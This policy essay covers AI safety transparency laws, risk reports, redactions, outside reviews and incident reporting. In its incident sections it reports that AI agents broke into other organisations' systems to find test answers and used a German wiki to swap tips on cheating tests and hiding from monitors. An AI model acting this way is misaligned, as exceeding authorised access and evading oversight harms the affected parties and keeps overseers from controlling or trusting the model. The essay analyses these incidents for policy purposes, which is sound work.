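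Some developers publish more than the law requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary safety framework, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier reports described.

| Document | Who receives it | When it is due | Public version |
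|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes within 30 days | Yes |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | By the model's release | Yes |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | No |
| EU Code Model Report | The AI Office | Normally by the time the model reaches the market | A summary, where necessary |
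| Anthropic's Risk Report (voluntary) | The public and staff, sometimes outside reviewers | Every three to six months | Yes, with redactions |

### From scope to decision

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk sets the minimum scope for a risk report. The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage by AI models, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat: individuals or small groups making known weapons, and better-funded teams inventing new ones. Cyberattack has no section of its own, though Anthropic covers it in a separate framework written for SB 53. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the same omission odd in the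 August edition, though he understood the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. A good report explains why it leaves out a risk and directs readers to any other document that covers it.

The law calls for a summary of the developer's assessments of what the model can do, and their results. A good report also names the model tested and gives the score that would have caused concern, fixed before the test. Anthropic did both for a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude without its safeguards scored 63%, plus or minus 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The ratio was 2.53, below the company's threshold of 2.8. If the 25% is exact, however, the margin of error allows any ratio from 2 to about 3, so the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. Anthropic also noted that the result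 was for an older model, Claude Opus 4, because it had not repeated the trial with Opus 4.6. Readers can work all of this out from the published table, which most summaries would not allow.

SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reduces risks, but the report on a particular model need only summarise the steps it took. A good report describes the safeguards and how the developer tested them, including who attacked them, for how long and which attacks succeeded. It also lists the users and channels that the safeguards do not cover. Anthropic's February report failed on this last point.

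That report described classifiers, filters meant to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the company's August disclosure that the classifiers had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with one of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the system. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Outside readers could not have found this gap from the February report, because Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

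The transparency report need not contain an overall rating of the risk that remains. Anthropic gives one in words, such as "very low" or "low", which are hard to test without a stated range of probabilities. It also distinguishes absolute risk, which the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does, from marginal risk, which its own models add to a world that already has its competitors' models. Readers should look for the absolute rating first, because each company can truthfully call its marginal risk small while the total becomes unacceptable.

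A risk report should say who decided that the risk was acceptable. SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its assessments before deployment, but not to name who is responsible. The EU Code calls for an account of how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk. A good report would also record dissent. Readers of the August report learned that senior staff had disagreed about raising the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models, but only because Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the draft and included that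 review in the report.

The EU Code is stricter than SB 53 about disclosing what would change a company's decision. It requires a Model Report to give the foreseeable conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. Anthropic's February report ends its section on automated research with a weaker promise, to write more comprehensive risk reports if the company becomes less confident that Opus 4.6 lacks the relevant abilities. A reader would want to know at what point the company would restrict the model or stop using it.

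### Redactions

SB 53 allows a developer to remove text to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each cut and justify it, as far as the reason for the cut permits, and must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can compare it with the published version. Anthropic's policy allows redactions on similar grounds and adds personal privacy, but its list is explicitly non-exhaustive. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly.

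Readers who cannot see redacted text can still ask whether the stated reason for the redaction fits the subject, if they know what the subject is. Instructions for growing a pathogen plainly raise a public-safety concern, whereas a description of a failed safeguard that the developer has since repaired may not. The contents page of Anthropic's February report lists an appendix as redacted without giving its title, so readers can't judge whether the missing material matters to the conclusions. A label such as "laboratory steps from a virology test" would have revealed little to an attacker.

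Another sign is whether somebody with less at stake has read the full version. Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal stress-testing team all the text redacted from its pilot report, and asked both whether the cuts were appropriate. For a later report on a model called Mythos Preview, Anthropic described two broad grounds for redaction: the text would increase the risk of misuse, or it was commercially sensitive and publishing it would bring too little public benefit. The second ground is more convenient for a company, because the company weighs the public's benefit against its own.

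The clearest dispute is over the August 2026 report. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 wrote in its review that Anthropic had cut an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and that an abstract version was possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published without the incident. If an abstract version was possible, Anthropic cut more than secrecy required. The only evidence outsiders have that it was possible is a review by Anthropic's own AI, which is a strange basis for public trust, although Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the objection.

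### One claim traced to its evidence

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was "very low". The danger it had in mind was that AI could speed up research so much that the global balance of power would shift, or that AI systems with harmful goals would be doing the research themselves. The argument had four steps:

1. The danger arises when AI can fully automate research in an important field.
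2. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields.
3. Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of even an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Anthropic supported the third step mainly with tests and a survey. The model solved an average of about 21 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software tasks. Anthropic's internal tests no longer supported the claim. The model scored near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems, and it scored 0.613 on a second internal set, above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out entry-level ability.

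The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether they thought it more than 50% likely that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none did.

METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's system card for the model disclosed that five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic then contacted them, and said that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

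The survey's wording was a more serious problem. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so sixteen such answers cannot show that a danger is very unlikely. The introduction also described the survey to staff as one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed a higher safety level, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers.

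METR also doubted the first step, because AI that ran every experiment while people still chose what to study could speed up progress dramatically without fully automating research. There is a hint of this in the survey, where the median respondent estimated that the model had doubled their productivity. But METR's trials have made it sceptical of such estimates, so the figure is weak evidence of acceleration too.

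METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating any field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

| Evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score | Largely, because the problems and the model are public |
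| Internal research tests | No |
| Five staff members first answered differently | Yes, by reading the system card as well |
| One of them never answered the question | No; METR learned this from Anthropic |
| Wording of the survey | Only through METR's review |
| No sign of automated research in public use | Yes, roughly |

An ordinary reader could therefore have found that the survey was weaker than it looked, but not how weak. Anthropic's right to veto publication limits what even METR's review can prove, although Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything.

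### Vague, late and rewritten commitments

A threshold is vague if two honest readers could see the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes one company's framework, under which it will not release a model that gives "significant uplift" towards a catastrophe, and will stop development if the model could "uniquely enable" one. "Significant" could mean almost any amount of help. "Uniquely" is worse, because a developer can argue that its model hasn't crossed the threshold by pointing to another company's model that offers similar help.

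Precise thresholds are hard to maintain because tests quickly become outdated as models improve. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each one. A reasonable compromise is for a company to publish a dated test and a score, and to replace them openly when they stop being useful. It should do so before it knows how its next model will perform.

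Thresholds were originally meant to commit companies in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who developed the idea with METR in 2023, explains that a company has a strong reason to build protections in time if it has declared a certain level of capability unsafe without them. That incentive disappears if the company expects to be able to move the threshold.

Anthropic has changed its policy several times in ways that loosened it. Anthropic (2026) lists the versions on a public page:

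- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level before building models that reached the current one.
- In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. It released its first models under that standard the same month.
- In February 2026 it dropped a promise to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did.
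- In May 2026 it changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The old version covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts.

The last change is the most troubling. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models might significantly help such attackers but concluded that the models did not meet the new threshold. The company may be right that the old wording was too broad. But it changed the rule when the rule was about to matter, and outside readers can't tell whether new knowledge or commercial pressure caused the change.

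Anthropic defends the February change by arguing that a careful company that pauses alone lets the least careful one set the pace. Zvi replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He later wrote that he now takes such documents seriously but not literally, because he expects companies to respond sensibly to danger and to rewrite any threshold that seems pointless when a model reaches it. His prediction is probably fair, and it means the public is relying on the company's judgement, which the thresholds were meant to constrain. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework this way as long as it publishes a justification. Readers should compare the date of each change with the release date of the next model.

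*Lateness* is easier to measure. A transparency report published after a model's release breaches SB 53, but a report can meet every deadline and still be too late to be useful. METR published its review of the February report on 8 May, when Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover. The August report came out on the 14th and covered events only up to 15 July, the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows. A month's gap matters because a company can develop a better model in a few months.

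A published correction should count in a developer's favour. In August Anthropic raised its February rating for the weapons risk affected by the missing filters from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. Zvi had doubted the value of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it could have kept quiet. If legislators and journalists punish admissions more harshly than silence, other developers will learn not to disclose their problems.

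### Alleged breaches of SB 53

The first public allegation came in February 2026, about six weeks after the act took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The framework called for extra safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities in such models. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had added these safeguards before release.

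OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report published with the model. According to Fortune, OpenAI held that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

This reply exposes a weakness in letting each developer write its own framework, because a company benefits from writing loose rules and explaining them later. Courts often read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 does not instruct courts to do the same with frameworks, and it excuses false statements about compliance that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. OpenAI may always have intended this reading, but its clarification would be much more convincing if the company had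 published it before it had a model whose compliance depended on it.

The second allegation depends less on interpretation. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and that according to the Midas Project it had not done so for its Astra models. Anyone can look for a published document, so outsiders can spot a missing one much more easily than a missing safeguard.

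Both allegations came from a private group and reached the public through a magazine. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Those channels can work for public documents but are much weaker for internal-use summaries, which only officials see. The Attorney General's power to seek penalties is of little use if nobody notices the breach.

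### What mandatory disclosure achieved elsewhere

No study has yet measured whether SB 53 makes frontier AI safer, so the best evidence comes from older disclosure laws. The most encouraging evidence concerns a 1996 federal law that required American water suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any breaches of drinking-water standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report directly, while smaller ones could use less direct methods.

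Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to estimate the effect on 517 suppliers in Massachusetts between 1990 and 2003. They compared the change in violations at suppliers that had to mail the reports with the change at the others. Among the larger suppliers, the policy reduced total violations by between 30% and 44%, and the more serious health violations by between 40% and 57%. But the results come from one state, and because suppliers do much of the testing themselves, part of the fall may reflect changes in testing or record-keeping.

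The US Toxics Release Inventory has a longer but more doubtful record. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day the first data appeared in June 1989. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This suggests that disclosure can work through investors even if hardly any members of the public read the data.

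Reported releases fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, but other environmental laws tightened over the same period, and the factories supplied their own numbers. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match changes in the concentrations in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also departed from the pattern that genuine measurements usually follow. The companies had some incentive to underreport their releases as well as reduce them, and AI developers have a similar incentive in reporting risks.

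Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2011) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that laws requiring disclosure usually fail. They examined loan terms, consumer contracts, medical consent forms and other disclosures meant to help ordinary people make decisions. For disclosure to work, legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and people must read it, understand it and use it well. Each step often fails, and most people ignore disclosures because they receive far too many. Legislators keep passing these laws because they cost the government little and offend few people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that the laws can do harm by taking the place of stronger protection.

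This argument has less force for frontier AI reports, because their useful readers are organisations such as METR and the Midas Project, along with journalists, investors and legislative staff. These readers have already found errors and apparent breaches in such documents. The argument would be close to decisive if the reports were meant for consumers, who will not read all 186 pages of Anthropic's August report before using a chatbot. The warning about weaker laws displacing stronger ones applies more directly, since California passed SB 53 after its governor had vetoed a bill with broader duties. It is hard to know whether the narrower act replaced something better or was the most that could pass.

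The water reports and the toxics inventory also used common measures, which AI reports lack. Readers could check a water supplier's results against a legal limit and compare the pounds of a chemical that two factories released. They cannot reliably compare Anthropic's "very low" with another developer's "high", because each company chooses its own tests, thresholds and scale. California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that reporting by frontier developers needs to be "standardized", but the act does not require any two developers to measure the same thing.

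## Reporting incidents to authorities and the public

After a serious incident, the law may give a developer only days to file a report. The developer still controls the early steps, because its own staff must notice the event, judge whether it meets the legal definition and decide whom to tell.

### From the first alert to a report

Incidents can be hard to recognize, even when staff see signs of them. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was training new research models and testing how well they could attack computer systems. The models worked as *agents*, which carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each action, and many of them were supposed to have no internet access. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. A security tool raised an alert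 on 27 June. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders traced the alert to agents misusing a shared internal service, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The service failed on 4 July and OpenAI took it offline the next day, but the leaders of that response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within a week the agents had broken into another company.

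These lapses matter legally because SB 53's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. If one team knows about an incident but the people responsible for reporting it do not, the company can argue that it has not discovered the incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 addressed this by also starting the reporting period when a developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

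A developer that recognises an incident has three audiences to inform. The affected party needs to know first, so that it can change its passwords and look for damage. An authority can compare incidents across companies and warn others. The public needs enough information to judge both the developer and the authority. Under SB 53, a developer has to report incidents only to authorities. Data breach laws may require a company to tell the people affected, but they are little help when an agent breaks into a system that holds no personal data.

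### Triggers and deadlines

SB 53 calls a reportable event a "critical safety incident". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* lists three kinds:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
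- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.

The act includes a fourth kind of reportable incident, which the law firm's summary leaves out. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Unlike the other three, this kind does not require anyone to have been harmed.

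| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent cases | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same kinds as in California | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
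| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days | As above |
| EU Code | Death of a person | 10 days | As above |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | As above |

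The EU Code allows companies ten days to report a death but two to report a failed power grid, probably because an infrastructure failure can spread while officials wait, whereas it may take days to establish that a model contributed to a death. The deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company need only reasonably suspect that the model caused the harm. The first report can therefore be short. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

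The binding rule behind the Code, Article 55 of the AI Act, requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines of 15 days and two days come from the Code, although Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, attributes them to Article 55. A company that has not signed the Code has more room to argue about what counts as undue delay.

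### Whether incident reports should be confidential

California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may share a report with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, but is not required to. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymized, aggregated summary each year in place of the individual reports.

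There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A useful report explains how a safeguard failed, often while other companies still have the same weakness, so publishing it could help attackers. Publicity also discourages reporting. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which a large developer might fear less than a week of bad headlines. The developer also first decides whether an event counts as an incident, and if every report became public, it would have a reason to read the definition as narrowly as possible.

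One argument against keeping incident reports secret is that the public summary will reveal very little, because so few companies are covered. If it records four incidents in a year, readers will not learn whether one developer had all four. An incident in February 2027 may not appear until January 2028. Secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny, since outsiders cannot tell whether they followed up on a report.

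California could publish more and still keep most of the benefit of confidentiality. Within a month, the state could release the developer's name, the date, the type of harm, and whether the developer has told the affected party. It could withhold the rest until the developer has fixed the problem. Some developers would report less willingly, but that is acceptable for serious incidents, which tend to become public anyway, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

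### The OpenAI agent incidents of 2026

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 11 July, OpenAI's agents entered its systems looking for the answers to a test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. Staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and published OpenAI's first statement (2026) on 21 July. OpenAI therefore told the public one day after learning that it was responsible, but about eight weeks after its own team saw the first signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety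 group, examined the agents' behaviour separately at OpenAI's invitation.

DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May 2026, OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits, using the site as a message board to swap tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups. Reuters made the story public on 4 September with Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, based on work by researchers including the head of Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

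OpenAI may have known for longer. The researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. Nolan reports that the agents used the site for roughly two months, which would put those visits in July. This evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI has not said when it learned of the episode. The public record has other flaws. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, dates the start to May 2023, three years too early.

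Researchers found more cases once they knew what to look for. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher.

On 18 June an AI agent entered a restricted portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the Australian government said the agent had reached no personal information. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

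Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. He was right, but his own government had known about it for 14 days without telling the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that officials' emails and texts show delays within the government too.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed unexpected activity by its agents involving US Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data. The agents had read public information, and OpenAI found no sign of a break-in. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported a more serious incident, in which agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office.

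At the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that these included four Australian government bodies.

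| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When the affected party knew | When the public knew | Who revealed it | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 20 July; first signs in late May | By 16 July; OpenAI's role on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 5; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| German wiki, from May | Weeks before 4 September, possibly in July | Moderator saw the edits by June; unclear when anyone explained them | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters | 96 to 126 |
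| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | 24 September | The prime minister | 98 |
| US government sites, dates unclear | By 25 September | Unclear | 25 September | OpenAI and Transluce | Unknown |
| Over 100 organisations, various dates | By 26 September | By 26 September | Start of October | OpenAI | Unknown |

Like OpenAI, Google was slow to report an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May, and Google confirmed this on 18 September, 110 to 140 days later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Anthropic announced three similar break-ins on 30 July after searching more than 141,000 of its own test runs, which suggests that developers can find such cases when they look for them.

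### Which incidents the rules covered

None of OpenAI's known incidents killed or injured anyone or came near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, so the first three triggers do not apply. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US "wouldn't actually cover these events".

He is probably right about most of them, but the fourth trigger is debatable. It requires both deception of the developer and evidence of greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face incident is the stronger evidence of risk, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", but whether it involved deception is less clear, because agents can break through a barrier without deceiving anyone. The wiki incident is better evidence of deception, because the agents discussed how to hide from monitors, but weaker evidence of risk, because hardly anyone used the site they damaged.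 OpenAI could also argue that its hacking test was designed to elicit what happened at Hugging Face, although a test of hacking skill doesn't really show whether a model will evade its own developer. If the trigger did apply to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to file a report by 4 August. The report would be confidential, so the public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed it.

New York's act was not in force. If it had been, the amended version would have raised much the same arguments as California's, and any report on the Hugging Face break-in would have been due by 23 July. The version the legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request and the critical failure of a developer's controls, if either provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would have fitted the break-in well, but New York narrowed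 it a few months beforehand.

The EU Code fits better still, because it names cyberattacks and gives companies five days to report them. The deadline for the Hugging Face incident was therefore 25 July. However, the AI Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which weakens the argument that the duties didn't apply. The wiki was German, but it was dormant, so it is hard to argue that the incident caused serious harm to property. OpenAI reported it anyway. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when, although the main question was whether OpenAI had reported promptly.

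The Medicare portal and the American sites are outside the EU and suffered little or no known damage, so none of the three rules clearly required a report on them. For most of the other organisations, nobody can judge whether a report was required without knowing who they are and what happened to them.

The gap is mainly in the definitions, because a shorter deadline would not have helped if the events did not count as reportable incidents. A better trigger would be any unauthorised entry by a model into somebody else's system, and the developer would have to tell the owner within a few days of recognising it. Developers would object, with some reason, that this would produce many trivial notices, because many of OpenAI's cases involved what it calls "agent spam", agents leaving posts on other people's websites. Legislators could limit the duty for spam to telling the site's owner and require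 a report to the state only when an agent gets past a security control.

### OpenAI's explanation of the delays

OpenAI has given three main reasons. The first is that it misunderstood the break-in. According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security problem, and only later as *misalignment*, in which a model pursues its task in ways its developers did not intend. This is believable for July, because a security team would look for stolen passwords and might not think to search for agents posting on a German wiki.

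The second reason is the amount of work. OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes of records, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company is working backwards month by month from the Hugging Face incident and telling affected parties as it finds them, starting with cases where a model may have bypassed security or disrupted a service. The size of the search could explain why it took until September to find an intrusion from June, but not silence about an incident that officials had already identified.

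OpenAI gave a third reason for not reporting the wiki episode. It said it had considered the episode similar to misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not made the episode public, and promised a reporting framework within weeks. The industry does lack a standard, as the gaps in the statutes show, but a company doesn't need one to write to a website's owner. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI directly, after the Hugging Face break-in, whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said it refused to answer.

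Four people familiar with the matter gave Seetharaman and Satter a less innocent account, saying that some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged the investigation. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, although California's Attorney General has issued a subpoena and the Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as conceding, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." In the same week as the announcement about the 100 organisations, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information, which may discourage its remaining staff from speaking up.

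### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has separate reporting systems for accidents and near misses. An aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident immediately. A pilot, controller or mechanic who makes a mistake that hurts nobody can instead send a confidential report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes identifying details and publishes reports in a searchable public database. In return, the Federal Aviation Administration will not fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they filed within ten days and have a clean record for the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

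The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash, but their warning stayed inside United. Even within OpenAI, what one team saw in May did not reach the colleagues who needed it in July.

Developers would probably welcome an arrangement like aviation's, but it would work less well for AI for two reasons. A pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands, whereas a report about a swarm of agents on an internal test could come from only a handful of companies. Aviation also gives immunity to individuals. If companies could get it too, a developer might escape a penalty for breaking into Hugging Face by reporting it on time.

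The bargain makes more sense for the engineers and for events that have not yet hurt anyone, like the alert of 27 June. If an on-call engineer could have described that alert to a body outside the company without risking their career or a lawsuit, the report might have reached someone at another developer who had seen the same thing. The body would have to be separate from the regulator, as NASA is, because people are reluctant to confess to an agency that can punish them.

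## Getting a company's safety claims reviewed from outside

A developer writes its own risk reports and usually its own incident reports, so the public needs someone outside the company to check them. Evaluators such as METR examine a company's models and records to answer technical questions. Auditors check a company's conduct against a standard. Civil society groups mostly rely on what the company has published.

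### Four choices in arranging a review

The company usually selects its own reviewer, so it can pick a lenient one and need not invite a harsh one back. Payment adds to the problem, but refusing payment does not solve it, because the reviewer still needs access. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for assessing developers' risks, though it uses access and computing credits that companies provide. A company that dislikes METR's findings can withhold access next time. One remedy is to let somebody other than the company's managers choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Zvi pointed out that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition.

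A reviewer's access determines which claims they can test. With only the published documents, a reviewer can find contradictions and missing promises. Being able to query the model also lets them repeat tests of what it can do. Internal records show whether safeguards ran as described, and might have let a reviewer catch the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. Staff can explain the records and mention others the reviewer did not know to ask for. Unless a law compels access, each of these steps requires more goodwill from the company, so the best-informed reviewers tend to depend on it most.

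A reviewer with only two days can make little use of even generous access. A longer review gives the reviewer time to notice that something is missing, ask for it and examine it.

The last choice is who controls publication. A company has good reason to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but if it can cut anything non-public, it can also cut embarrassing evidence. METR partly addresses this by stating at the top of a report whether the company cut anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers then know when something important is missing, though not what it is.

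### Evaluators with access

In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other material. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have improved some parts. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and the revision.

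METR did the same with the section on automated research, where it had found the staff survey inadequate, and advised readers to rely on its review of the original. This is a valuable precedent, because if a reviewer publishes only its opinion of the corrected text, the company gets a favourable review and the public never learns what was wrong.

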